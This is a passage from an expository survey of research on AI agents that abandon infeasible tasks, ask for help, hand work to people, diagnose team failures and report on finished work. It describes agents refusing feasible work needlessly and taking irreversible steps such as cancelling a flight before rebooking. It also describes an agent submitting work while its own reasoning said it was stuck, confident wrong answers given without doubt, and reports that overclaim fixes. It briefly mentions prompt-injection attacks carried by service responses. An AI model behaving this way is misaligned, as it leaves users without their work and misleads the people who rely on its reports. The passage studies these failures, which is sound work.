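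The rule about who records the abandonment prevented notes written by the harness from counting as the agent's. In one condition, the harness inspected the environment and could write the abandonment notes itself. This produced valid notes for 53 of the 64 tasks, all written by the harness. They are not evidence of the agent's judgement, though a user may not care which part of the system stops the work.

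### Changing the harness

Chen and colleagues then tried to close the gap without retraining the model. A second copy of GPT-5.5 read the records of earlier runs and proposed changes to the harness, such as new prompts, checks or stopping rules. Each of eight rounds tested three proposals and kept the best harness so far. One search rewarded only fully correct responses to blocked tasks. A separate search also rewarded completing feasible ones, and the changes it kept included a feasibility check at the end of a run.

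| Tasks | Search rewarding abandonment only | Search rewarding both |
|---|---|---|
| Command line, blocked, used in the search | 45% → 94% | 53% → 77% |
| Command line, feasible, used in the search | Not tested | 56% → 72% |
| Retail, blocked, used in the search | 42% → 61% | 41% → 52% |
| Retail, feasible, used in the search | Not tested | 41% → 63% |
| Retail, blocked, new | 25% → 25% | 31% afterwards |
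| Retail, feasible, new | 59% → 28% | 59% afterwards |

The large gains were on the tasks used to choose the harness. On 32 new blocked retail tasks, the harness chosen for abandonment alone got 8 right, the same as before the search. The harness chosen for both goals got 10, but with one run per task, two extra successes could easily be due to chance. Chen and colleagues have no full results on new blocked command-line tasks, so nobody knows whether the rise to 94% would hold on those.

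The search that optimized only for abandonment also seems to have made the agent worse at feasible tasks. On the new feasible retail tasks, successes fell from 19 to 9 out of 32. The agent didn't needlessly abandon any of them, so the loss came from failed attempts. That search never tested feasible tasks, so it could keep a change that made the agent worse at them. On 45 feasible command-line tasks outside the search, a harness chosen only for abandonment solved 56%, compared with 64% for the one chosen for both goals. It needlessly abandoned 4.4% of them, compared with 0.7%, which explains less than half of the difference in tasks solved.

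The agent's estimates of whether a task was feasible could improve without its behaviour improving. In a separate probe on the new retail tasks, Chen and colleagues asked the agent for the probability that each task was feasible. With the harness chosen for abandonment alone, the AUROC of these estimates rose from 0.63 to 0.86, yet the agent handled no more blocked tasks correctly and completed fewer feasible ones. The probe didn't control the agent's actions, so better estimates needn't change its behaviour.

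Traps remained the hardest tasks. None of the three retail harnesses, including the original, correctly abandoned any of the 11 new traps, even when the scoring ignored the stated reason for stopping. An agent that checks feasibility only at the start will miss an obstacle that appears later.

Asking the agent to reconsider had mixed results. With the harness chosen for both goals, one neutral challenge led the retail agent to correct 58% of its wrong feasibility judgements and reverse only 2.5% of its right ones. It also made the agent abandon 3.5% of the feasible tasks it had judged correctly. On command-line tasks, the challenge never produced a fully correct response when the agent had failed to abandon a blocked task.

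### Pressing on and refusing needlessly

An agent can continue when it should stop, or stop when it should continue. A test that measures only one of these errors rewards the other. If a benchmark gives one point for a correct result and zero otherwise, even a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores higher on average than an honest refusal. If a benchmark contains only impossible tasks, an agent that refuses everything gets a perfect score.

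*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by scoring tasks in pairs. Each of its 263 pairs has one task the agent should carry out and a near-copy with a single change that means the agent should refuse or ask. The agent scores only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. An agent that ignores the content and acts with probability *p* gets a pair right with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 25%.

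The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and 13 scored below 50%. Skill at ordinary tasks was largely unrelated to skill at knowing when not to act, so Liu and colleagues conclude that making agents more capable will not be enough to close the gap.

Some agents stopped only after doing harm. When a user asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure, models cancelled first, found no suitable seat and then reported that the rebooking had failed, which left the user with no flight. A judge reading only the final message might count this as a proper refusal, so Liu and colleagues also check the record of tool calls for actions that change something. An agent can avoid this failure by finishing all its read-only checks before taking any step it can't undo.

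Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, studied agents that lack a necessary tool. They ran three models on existing tasks, found the tools that every successful run had used, and removed those tools. People checked a sample of the resulting tasks and confirmed that about 94% were impossible. Nine models then had to decide whether to attempt each task or stop. GPT-5.5 wrongly continued least often, in 23.5% of cases, and Qwen3.5-9B most often, in 73.9%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed more of the feasible tasks than any other model, but wrongly continued on 54.6% of the impossible ones.

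Splitting the work between a planner and an executor lowered the average rate of wrongly continuing with impossible tasks from 54.6% to 17.5%. A planner that has to assign a tool to every step may be more likely to notice when a tool is missing. But a team that stopped on every task would score 0%, so before adopting such a team, a developer would also need to know how many feasible tasks it turns down.

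### When sources disagree

An agent doing research may find a source that contradicts what it believes. It can look for further evidence, and if the conflict remains, it can tell the user. Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate but Not Humble*, scored agents separately on three behaviours:

- Identify: the agent notices the conflict while working. The score is F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of flagged runs that belong to the conflict set) with recall *R* (the share of runs in that set that the agent flags) as 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).
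- Solve: after noticing a conflict, the agent makes a new tool call, doesn't repeat an earlier one, and finishes with an answer. This measures the attempt, whether or not the answer is right.
- Escalate: when its final answer is wrong, the agent tells the user that it is uncertain.

The researchers tested agents built from five combinations of harness and model. They gave the agents pairs of contradictory passages, harder research questions on which the underlying model confidently held a wrong belief, and control questions with no such conflict. GPT-5 was the main judge.

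On BrowseComp, a set of difficult web searches, Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 had an Identify score of 90.0%, but it followed up on only 37.9% of the conflicts it noticed and admitted no doubt in any of its wrong answers. On GAIA, a set of general research tasks, OpenHands running GPT-5 scored zero on all three behaviours, although it answered 51% of the conflict questions correctly. Across agents and benchmarks, higher accuracy was associated with less follow-up and less admission of doubt.

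In runs that ended with a wrong answer, mentions of the right answer were most common in the first 10% of the steps, so the agents usually had time to act. Sun and colleagues suggest that training and benchmarks may discourage agents from raising doubts, because they can give credit for a confident guess but not for admitting uncertainty.

Sun and colleagues then added a short instruction to consider other readings of the evidence and name unresolved conflicts. On the conflict questions in MoNaCo, which require combining many documents, the agents admitted doubt far more often but became less accurate:

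| Model | Wrong answers that admitted doubt | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.6% → 60.7% | 30.1% → 23.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.9% → 60.8% | 8.3% → 3.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 16.7% → 44.9% | 26.9% → 25.9% |

The models could evidently express doubt when told to. But Escalate covers only wrong answers, so an agent that attached a warning to every answer would score 100%. The rise therefore doesn't show that the warnings got better at distinguishing wrong answers from right ones. The scores are also approximate, since the GPT-5 judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators on only 70% of the Identify cases and 72% of the Escalate cases they checked.

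### Asking at the right moment

Some information exists only in a person's head, so an agent can't find it by searching. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed three to five such details from each of 300 software and database tasks. One task asked for a count of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent could ask a simulated colleague questions, but the colleague revealed a missing detail only when asked about it.

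With all the details supplied, four leading models solved 75–89% of the tasks within three tries. When details were missing and the models had to decide what to ask, they solved 4–24%. The gaps usually became apparent only during the work. In database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 uncovered 61% of the missing details when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the task description. An agent that asked all its questions at the start would therefore miss most of the gaps.

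The GPT models rarely asked questions and built on wrong assumptions. Claude more often noticed that something was missing but didn't always act on it. In 45% of the failures that the study attributed to poor alignment with the request, Claude wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

Trinh and colleagues score questions by F1, so that an agent can't do well by asking about everything. An agent that asks 50 questions and uncovers four of five missing details has a recall of 80%. If only four of the questions were relevant, its precision is 8% and its F1 score is 14.5%.

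Training can help a model choose when to ask questions. Researchers rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model with 0.3 points for each question about a missing detail and deducted 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. Under these rewards alone, a question raises the expected score if it has more than a 25% chance of being relevant and new. A final reward depended on the share of missing details the model had uncovered. On new tasks, the model asked better questions and solved more problems. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that it learned more than a list of questions for one kind of task.

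### Looking things up only when needed

Gathering information also uses resources, and irrelevant material can mislead a weak model. In *Agentic Knowledgeable Self-awareness*, Qiao, Qiu and colleagues (2025) used a method they call KnowSelf to train agents to choose at each step whether to act at once, reflect first or fetch advice from a small knowledge base.

The training labels come from the agent's own attempts at tasks with known solutions. At each step, the agent predicts the next action. If the prediction matches the solution, the step is labelled "act". If it doesn't, the agent tries again, and the step is labelled "reflect" if the second attempt is correct or "fetch knowledge" if it isn't. The agent learns to imitate these labelled steps, then trains further on pairs of correct outputs and its own wrong ones. In use, it writes a special marker to start reflecting or to request advice.

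In ALFWorld, a simulated household, a KnowSelf agent built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 84.3% while using a knowledge base for 15% of its actions. Two other trained agents that received knowledge at every step scored 75.4% and 77.6%, and one that never received any scored 78.4%. With KnowSelf, the smaller Gemma-2B scored 79.9% and used the knowledge base for 26% of its actions, as expected of a weaker model.

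KnowSelf labels any action that differs from the recorded solution as a mistake, although another action might work equally well. The labels also depend on the knowledge base having the answer. KnowSelf has no label for impossible tasks, so an agent can't learn from it when to give up.

### A threshold for robots that ask for help

Conformal prediction can set a failure detector's alarm threshold to limit false alarms. It can also limit a robot's failures by deciding when the robot should ask for help. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) introduced this second use with a system called KnowNo. A language model proposes four possible next steps, the system adds "an option not listed here", and the model assigns a probability to each of the five options. KnowNo keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold. If exactly one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise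 it asks a person to choose.

To set the threshold, developers collect *N* example situations, label the correct option in each, and record the probability the model gave it. If they will accept a failure rate of *ε*, they arrange these probabilities from lowest to highest and use the one in position

*k* = (*N* + 1) × *ε*, rounded down.

Suppose a delivery company has 19 labelled instructions and accepts a failure rate of 20%. Then *k* = 20 × 0.2 = 4. If the four lowest probabilities that the model gave to correct options are 0.08, 0.15, 0.22 and 0.30, the threshold is 0.30. A customer now writes "leave it at the back":

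| Option | Probability | Kept with 20% failures allowed | Kept with 5% allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back door | 0.48 | Yes | Yes |
| Garden shed | 0.34 | Yes | Yes |
| Back gate | 0.12 | No | Yes |
| House behind | 0.04 | No | No |
| An option not listed here | 0.02 | No | No |

Two options reach the threshold, so the robot asks whether the customer means the door or the shed. If the company accepts a failure rate of only 5%, *k* is 1 and the threshold falls to 0.08. The robot then has to include the gate in its question, and it will ask about more instructions overall.

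The guarantee follows from the same ranking argument as the alarm threshold. The correct option for a new instruction misses the threshold only if its probability falls in the lowest four of 20 places, which happens 20% of the time. This holds even if the model's probabilities are poorly calibrated, although a worse model makes the robot ask for help more often. In Ren and colleagues' kitchen tasks, KnowNo needed help in 67% of cases with the model PaLM 2 and 86% with GPT-3.5 to meet an 85% target.

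The guarantee holds on average over possible sets of examples and new instructions, so a particular set of 19 could miss the target. Ren and colleagues therefore used 400 examples and a stricter threshold, which gives a 99% chance that the set they drew meets the target. For plans with several steps, they scored each example by the lowest probability the model gave to a correct step, so that the guarantee covers the whole plan.

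The guarantee covers all tasks together, including those where a person helps. Suppose the robot asks for help with 50 of 100 deliveries and completes all of those, but fails 20 of the 50 it handles alone. It meets the 80% target even though it succeeds only 60% of the time when it doesn't ask.

Again, the assumption most likely to fail in use is that new situations resemble the examples. If the company moves the robot from private houses to a hospital, where "the back" means a loading bay, the guarantee no longer holds at the old threshold, and the method has no way to detect this. The guarantee also assumes that the person answers correctly, that the text given to the model describes the scene accurately, and that the robot can carry out the chosen step. In the kitchen tests, the robot chose a correct plan 87% of the time, above the 85% target, but completed only 76% of the tasks.

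A robot may need to ask for help often to reach a target success rate. When a robot arm using KnowNo sorted food over several steps, it chose correct plans in 76% of trials, compared with 41% without help, but it asked at least one question in 92% of trials.

### Handing work to a person

After asking a question, an agent resumes work once someone answers, whereas in a handover a person takes over the work. *Agentic Metacognition* (Xu, 2025) proposes a second, smaller agent that monitors the first and triggers a handover under fixed rules. It does so when the first agent repeats the same tool call with the same inputs (for instance, three times), when a step takes unusually long, or when the task is too complex or the stakes are too high. The person receives the original request, the full log, any partial results, the current state of the task and an explanation of why the agent stopped.

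These are sensible rules, but the evidence for them is weak. In Xu's prototype, the success rate was 75.8% without the monitor and 83.6% with it. Only 3 of the 517 monitored runs ended in a handover, and one of those counted as a success, so handovers can't explain the 44 additional successes. The runs lasted about a tenth of a millisecond on average, far too short for a language model to do any work or for a person to take over. The experiment doesn't show how well people finish work that an agent hands them.

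The state of the task may be the most urgent part of a handover. Suppose the coding agent pauses bookings to convert the reservation database, and the conversion fails halfway. The owner needs to know at once that bookings are still paused, which records have the new format and where the backup is. If the agent can safely restore the old database and resume bookings before handing over, the owner can look into the failure without keeping customers waiting.

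## Finding the cause of a failure

Diagnosis works back from a symptom to the part or decision that caused it. A symptom, such as a room double-booked by a reservation program or an alarm from a monitor, shows that something is wrong but not which part to repair. For machines, much of the diagnosis can be done by logical deduction, because engineers know how each part should behave. Nobody has such a description of a team of language-model agents, so researchers rely on records of failed runs and, increasingly, on changing one step and running the rest again.

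### Which parts could be broken

In 1987, Raymond Reiter and, separately, Johan de Kleer and Brian Williams published the logic of model-based diagnosis. The method starts from a set of observations and a system description, which covers how the parts connect and what each part does when it works.

A diagnosis program assumes that certain parts work, calculates what should follow and compares the result with the observations. If they contradict each other, at least one of those parts must be broken, and together the parts form a conflict set. A diagnosis is a set of parts, Δ, for which there is no contradiction between

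system description + observations + "every part in Δ is broken" + "every other part works".

A diagnosis is minimal if no smaller set of parts within it is also a diagnosis. Reiter proved that the minimal diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflict sets. A hitting set contains at least one part from every conflict set.

The standard example is a circuit of three multipliers and two adders:

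| Part | Calculation | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | 3 × 2 | 6 |
| M2 | 2 × 3 | 6 |
| M3 | 2 × 3 | 6 |
| A1 | Output of M1 + output of M2 | 12 |
| A2 | Output of M2 + output of M3 | 12 |

A1 reads 10, and A2 correctly reads 12. If M1, M2 and A1 all worked, A1 would read 12, so {M1, M2, A1} is a conflict. If M3 and A2 work, M2 must have supplied 6 for A2 to read 12. If M1 and A1 also work, A1 should then read 12, so {M1, M3, A1, A2} is a conflict too.

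M1 belongs to both conflicts, and so does A1, so either part alone would explain the readings. M2 is only in the first conflict, so it needs a partner from the second. There are four minimal diagnoses:

| Diagnosis | How it explains the readings | M1's output | M2's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| {M1} | M1 gives 4 | 4 | 6 |
| {A1} | A1 adds 6 and 6 and gives 10 | 6 | 6 |
| {M2, M3} | M2 gives 4, and M3 gives 8 | 6 | 4 |
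| {M2, A2} | M2 gives 4, and A2 adds 4 and 6 and gives 12 | 6 | 4 |

A2's correct reading does not rule out a fault in M2, because in the last two diagnoses a second fault hides the effect of the first.

One more measurement narrows the list. If M1's output is 4, {M1} is the only minimal diagnosis left. If it is 6, the other three remain. Measuring M2's output instead would separate the single faults from the double ones.

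De Kleer and Williams choose the measurement that should leave the least uncertainty, which they measure by entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

where *p* is the probability of each diagnosis. Suppose each part fails independently 1% of the time, and only these four diagnoses are possible. {M1} and {A1} then have probabilities of about 49.5% each, and the double faults about 0.5% each, which gives an entropy of 1.08 bits. Measuring M1 leaves 0.08 bits on average. Measuring M2 leaves 1.00, because it will almost certainly read 6 and leave M1 and A1 equally suspect.

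This logic depends on an accurate description. If two wires touch where the description shows no connection, every part may be working, but the program will still report one as broken. The number of combinations of working and broken parts also grows quickly, from 32 for five parts to about 10<sup>30</sup> for 100, so practical programs generate the most likely diagnoses first.

### Livingstone in flight

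NASA tried model-based diagnosis in space in May 1999, when software called Remote Agent took control of the probe Deep Space 1. One component of Remote Agent made plans, another carried them out, and a third, Livingstone, diagnosed faults and proposed recoveries.

Livingstone's model gave each piece of hardware several modes, such as open, closed, stuck open and stuck closed for a valve, and gave each failure a probability. When the sensor readings contradicted the expected modes, Livingstone used the conflicts to search for the most probable combination of modes that fitted the readings. It then looked for the commands that would take the least effort to restore the functions the plan required.

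Engineers simulated several faults during the flight. Livingstone reactivated an electronics unit that had apparently stopped responding. It attributed one contradictory reading to a bad sensor rather than to the switch the sensor measured. When a thruster valve seemed to be stuck closed, it switched to a control mode that didn't need that thruster.

A real fault also occurred. Two processes in the component that carried out plans were waiting for each other, so Remote Agent stopped issuing commands. Livingstone could not diagnose the fault because its model described the spacecraft's hardware but not the software running on it. People on the ground found the cause, and a shorter second experiment completed the remaining tests.

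### Acting to find out more

Livingstone mostly interpreted the readings it received. In active diagnosis, a system chooses some of its actions partly for what they will reveal about the failure. For example, a robot may run tests on itself after an alarm, but it has to stop working to do so. If it keeps working as usual, it may never learn which of the possible causes is the real one.

When a system can reach its goal in several ways, it can look for the cause of a failure while it keeps working. Suppose a large printer has two print engines, and a sheet comes out torn after passing through the feeder, the left engine and the stapler. The printer can send the next job through the right engine, using the same feeder and stapler, and can still produce the customer's document. If that sheet tears too, the feeder or the stapler is probably at fault. If it comes out intact, the left engine is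 the more likely cause.

If a printer has one permanent fault and eight equally likely suspects, it will find the fault in three jobs by routing each job through half of the remaining suspects. Each job then has a 50% chance of failing, which makes it as informative as possible but also ruins many documents. If a ruined document is expensive, the printer should choose routes that are less likely to fail, even though the diagnosis will take longer.

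Intermittent faults take longer to diagnose. If a faulty engine tears one sheet in ten, each clean sheet lowers the odds that the engine is faulty by only a tenth. After 20 clean sheets, the odds are still about 12% of what they were.

Carlini's compiler test applied the same idea to software, narrowing down the faulty file while the agents kept building the kernel.

### Naming the ways agent teams fail

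Nobody can write down what the reviewer in a team of language-model agents should output for every input, so researchers have begun by describing how such teams fail. *StepFinder* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites failure rates of 41–86.7% across representative benchmarks.

The best-known taxonomy is MAST, which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. They derived 14 failure modes from 150 traces, and their dataset now covers more than 1,600. The modes fall into three groups:

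| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Specification and system design | Ignoring the task's requirements, repeating steps, not knowing when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | Withholding information, ignoring another agent's input |
| Verification and termination | Stopping too early, checking incompletely or wrongly |

According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), this work shows that breakdowns in coordination and flaws in system design do as much harm as errors by individual models. The review also describes a study of about 10,000 single-agent runs in which a poorly specified plan did more harm than having no plan.

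A taxonomy helps developers know what to look for, but labeling a finished run doesn't establish why it failed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) point out in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that the verification failures in the MAST taxonomy are also frequent in successful runs, so skipped checks may be common without causing failure.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp met a similar problem when they tried to find which route most often carried the malicious instructions that led agents to act unsafely. Responses from online services carried 84.9% of the successful attacks, but they were also the route in 84.6% of the test cases the researchers could classify, so the figure mostly reflected the mix of cases in the benchmark. After adjustment, the odds ratio between the two main routes was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, which is consistent with no difference.

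### Who failed, and when?

Failure attribution is a narrower task than building a taxonomy. It means identifying which agent and which step caused a particular failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first benchmark for it, Who&When, built from 184 failures by 127 agent teams. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the logs. They were unsure of 15–30% of their labels and settled those by discussion.

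The researchers then had GPT-4o look for the agent and step responsible for each failure in three ways. It read the whole log at once, went through it step by step until it saw a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the log that seemed to contain the mistake. Reading the whole log identified the right agent most often, 53.5% of the time, while going step by step identified the right step most often, 14.2% of the time. On the shorter logs, of at most ten steps, reading the whole log found the right step less often than random guessing would. On the longest, of 93–130 steps, all three methods found the right step close to 0% of the time.

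The diagnoses were more useful when totaled across many failures. For one five-agent system, all three methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures, which helps a developer decide what to improve even if many individual diagnoses are wrong.

Results improved in 2026, partly because researchers supplied more information about each failure. The Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote but not what it had received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that these missing inputs make at least 21% of the cases impossible to attribute reliably. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failures with full inputs, settings and a working copy of the system. When they hid the inputs and settings, accuracy in identifying the step that caused the failure fell from 30% to 17%.

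Training also helps. StepFinder and *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) train small networks on labelled failures to learn how the steps of a run relate to one another.

| Benchmark | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | GPT-4o, whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Who&When | GPT-4o, step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| TraceElephant | Agent that searches the full trace | 65.9% | 30.3% |
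| TraceElephant | The same, with reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| TracerTraj | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, prompted | 54.3% | 32.7% |
| TracerTraj | StepFinder | 75.2% | 52.7% |
| TracerTraj | ASCon | 81.0% | 63.3% |

The rows for different benchmarks aren't comparable. An automated process labelled the failures in TracerTraj, partly by planting errors in runs, and planted errors may be easier to recognise than natural ones. The TraceElephant figures come from tests in which the diagnosing model knew the correct answer to the task. Without that answer, its accuracy in identifying the step that caused the failure was 26.1%, or 27.6% with reruns.

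### What counts as the decisive step

These benchmarks differ in which step a system must identify. Suppose a team works on the reservation program. At step 2, a researcher agent misreports the rule about end times. At step 4, a coder writes the comparison to match. At step 6, a reviewer, whose job is to check the code against the project's rule, approves it. At step 8, another agent installs the patch, which cancels 30 valid bookings and emails the customers. At step 10, a customer complains.

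| Definition of the decisive step | Step |
|---|---|
| Earliest step whose correction would have saved the run | 2 |
| Earliest point after which failure is unavoidable, given each agent's duties | 6 |
| Earliest action after which no correct sequence can reach the goal | 8 |
| First visible symptom | 10 |

Who&When uses the first definition. A step is decisive if correcting it would turn the failed run into a successful one, and the label goes to the earliest such step. *DCFA* (2026) defends this choice on the grounds that it gives the developer the most useful place to make a repair.

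The definition does not specify what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues assume that the later actions are adjusted to be correct too, so correcting the first serious mistake always saves the run. If the same agents continue by themselves, as in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), they may make a new mistake, and the run may still fail.

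Chen and colleagues use the second definition. They consider an error recoverable as long as a later agent is supposed to catch it, so they blame the reviewer that missed it. This suits a developer who wants to know which safeguard failed, but blaming the reviewer would not stop the researcher agent from misreporting the next rule.

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, apply the third definition strictly. They replayed failed runs from τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, to find the first database change that made the goal unreachable. Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) included such a change. In most of the others, the agent gave up while the task was still possible.

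For those failures, the benchmark's label marks the point where the agent gave up, which is usually near the end. Always picking the last step was therefore right 67–96% of the time on three sets of runs. This beat every method Naagarajan and Streif tried on those runs, including a GPT-4o judge, but it did little better than chance on the failures with a step that replay could verify.

They recommend reporting how far a method exceeds the best rule based on position alone. On the machine-built teams in Who&When, always naming the first step is right 15.9% of the time. Published methods score between 12.5% and 51.6%, so some clearly do better than this rule and others do not. The comparison is especially important for StepFinder, which uses a step's position as part of its score.

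### Several defensible causes

Choosing a definition of cause doesn't always settle which step caused a failure. Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* that one failure often has several defensible causes. For example, a team of agents might write code to answer a question that it could also have answered by searching the web. If the answer is wrong, an analyst who expected a search will blame the step where the team skipped it, while one who accepts the decision to write code will blame a later bug.

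In and colleagues asked three experts to mark every step they thought had contributed to each of 289 failures, without steering them towards one strategy. The experts disagreed in up to about 60% of cases. The researchers therefore rank steps by how many experts marked them, and suggest that developers begin with the steps all three marked.

They also conclude that language models are better at attribution than earlier benchmarks suggest. When sampled several times, models found many of the causes that different experts had named. The conclusion is plausible, since a benchmark with one label per failure marks every other reasonable answer wrong. But a model that gives several answers is more likely to match one of several labels by luck, so these results, like the older ones, need to be compared with guessing.

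Model-based diagnosis has always allowed for more than one possible cause. It returned four diagnoses for the circuit, then used a measurement to choose among them. For a failed run, the equivalent is to change the suspected step and see what happens.

### Changing a step and running it again

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) scores diagnoses without human labels by testing the fix each one proposes. Small models did office work for a simulated online shop, such as calculating refunds for late deliveries. Another model then read each failed run and named one step and one action to replace it. The researchers restored the shop to its state just before that step, made the replacement and let the original model continue.

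An agent may succeed on a second try for no particular reason, so the researchers also reran it from the same point with its original action. Each version ran five times, and the score, called causal repair, is

share of successes with the new action − share of successes with the original action.

The control matters. When the researchers chose steps at random and changed nothing, 27.7% of the reruns succeeded.

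In one run of 44 steps, the agent had sent a customer an incomplete email. Nine of 13 models rewrote the email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of five reruns, compared with one in five for the original. Two other models made the agent look up a specific order at step 34, which raised its successes from none to three. Changing either step could therefore repair the run, as In and colleagues would expect. The test also showed that one model's diagnosis was harmful, because successes fell from three to none when the model changed a refund at step 42.

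Over 62 failures, Grok 4.7 had the highest causal repair score, at 51.3 points, and the lowest score was 32.3. No difference between any two models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Five of the failures could not be repaired by any model. Always naming the last step as the cause cut GPT-6.1 Sol's score from 45.2 to 28.1.

Agreement with a label was a weak guide to usefulness. GPT-6 Astra matched the other models' majority choice of step more often than any other model, but ranked eighth in causal repair. Knowing that a run had failed helped some models. When GPT-6.1 Sol had to watch the same runs as they happened and step in once, its score fell to 30.6, but three other models showed no clear drop.

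These scores are better evidence of how well models diagnose other models' failures than of how well they diagnose their own, because the models that failed were small and the diagnosing models were mostly larger. The scores also measure how well a model finds the point where a run can be saved, which isn't necessarily where it first went wrong.

### When a rerun can mislead

A rerun is informative only if it starts from the same state as the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the state of a simulated environment at 24 points and restored it several times. The restored copies matched one another, and a digital fingerprint confirmed that the saved states were identical. But the copies differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed at random 5% of the time, and at 20 points when the failure rate was 20%. The snapshot had left out the current position in the random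 number sequence used to determine when a tool would fail. Once they saved and restored that position too, every copy matched the original.

Comparing the copies only with one another would have missed the error, as would checking only the final results, which were the same in every case. Canale and Soulis avoided the problem by using a simulator with no randomness and confirming that each replayed step reproduced the recorded output exactly. Live systems are harder to restore because some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

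A full rerun can also differ from the original run for reasons unrelated to the change being tested. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) therefore replays a single decision with altered information and looks only at that decision. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) resamples a step many times and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts.

A test that changes one step at a time can miss interacting faults, much as M2 and M3 hid each other's effects in the circuit. Suppose the web form and the file import both accept overlapping bookings, and the task counts as done only when neither does. Fixing either one alone leaves the run a failure, so the test would miss both. *Causal Agent Replay* uses Shapley values for such cases, averaging each fix's contribution over every possible order of applying the fixes. Whichever fix comes second turns failure into success, so each gets half the credit. The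 evidence for the method so far comes from synthetic examples with known causes.

A failed repair doesn't rule out a suspected cause, since the repair itself may have been wrong. *DoVer* (2025) tests each suspected cause by making a specific change, such as editing a message or plan, and resuming the run. This turned 18–28% of failed attempts at web research and general questions into successes, and 49% of failures on a set of mathematics problems. The remaining failures include cases where the diagnosis was wrong, the fix was poor, or the agents couldn't have done the task anyway.

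### Confirming a repair

A successful rerun shows that a change worked once. To confirm a lasting repair, an agent should first reproduce the failure, then show that it disappears when the fix is applied and returns when the fix is removed. For the reservation program, the test is a booking that starts just as another ends. The faulty version rejects this booking, and the corrected version accepts it.

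The agent must then run the project's other tests, in case the fix broke something else. It should also look for the same mistake elsewhere, such as in the calendar export. Correcting the code won't restore the 30 cancelled bookings. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment on chains of software repairs in which agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started each repair from correct code, but 36.5% when they started from the code their earlier repairs had produced.

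Intermittent failures need repeated tests. If a fault causes 20% of runs to fail, the chance that every run succeeds with the fault still present doesn't fall below 5% until the 14th run.

An agent can use a description of its own work to find what to repair. SAMI, an agent at Georgia Tech, introduces online students to others with similar interests, using facts it extracts from their posts. *A Metacognitive Architecture for Correcting LLM Errors in AI Agents* (Kim, Islam and Goel, 2026) describes how SAMI was given a model of its own tasks, with the inputs, outputs and method of each. When a student objects that they don't live in Seoul, SAMI compares the complaint with its task descriptions, traces the error to the extraction step, corrects the stored location and explains the change.

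In 20 test cases, SAMI located the error correctly in 15, corrected its records in 18 and gave a sound explanation in all 20. So it sometimes made the right correction after a wrong diagnosis. Such a correction may satisfy the student, but it wouldn't help a developer prevent the next error. With more detailed complaints, SAMI succeeded in every case. However, the student had already detected the error, which is often the harder part.

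*Dittany* (Sun, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that detects and repairs failures while a team is still working. Before the work starts, Dittany lists what each subtask must deliver, how to check it and which later subtasks depend on it. If a result fails its check, Dittany first tries to repair the action that produced it, using the information available. If that can't work, Dittany adds or changes other subtasks and keeps the results that still pass.

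In one example, a team had to plan a family trip for $3,000 and chose lodging for $2,880 and transport for $720. Each choice was valid on its own, but together they were $600 over budget. Choosing again from the same list would have failed, because no suitable lodging on it fit within the $2,280 left after transport. Dittany kept the transport, ordered a new search, found lodging for $1,980 and checked the new total of $2,700.

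Sun and colleagues tested Dittany on 9,000 tasks in 30 applications. It raised accuracy from 58.0% to 84.8% and used about 18% more tokens. The best of four other repair methods reached 63.5%, and two did worse than no repair. Repairing only the current action also lowered accuracy, to 52.5%, which suggests that the cause often lay outside the step where the problem appeared.

| | Passed with Dittany | Failed with Dittany |
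|---|---|---|
| Passed without it | 4,790 | 431 |
| Failed without it | 2,838 | 941 |

Dittany fixed 75% of the failed tasks, but 8% of the tasks that had passed now failed. Some changes in both groups may be due to chance, since the same model can respond differently on a second run. Four applications did worse with Dittany. Three of them had already succeeded on more than 96% of their tasks, so there were few failures to fix and many successful tasks that could fail on the second run.

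## Reporting what was done and what was missed

An agent's report on a finished task is often the only part of its work that anyone reads. A developer who hands over a task and returns hours later decides from the report whether to accept the work. An agent that resumes the project in a new session relies on the previous session's notes. Suppose the coding agent fixes the reservation program's web form, never looks at the file import, and reports that the program no longer accepts overlapping bookings. The next agent adds automatic room assignment, assuming that claim is true. When a double booking appears weeks later, the agent will probably search its new code first, because the notes describe the old fault as fixed.

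### Admission, omission and overclaim

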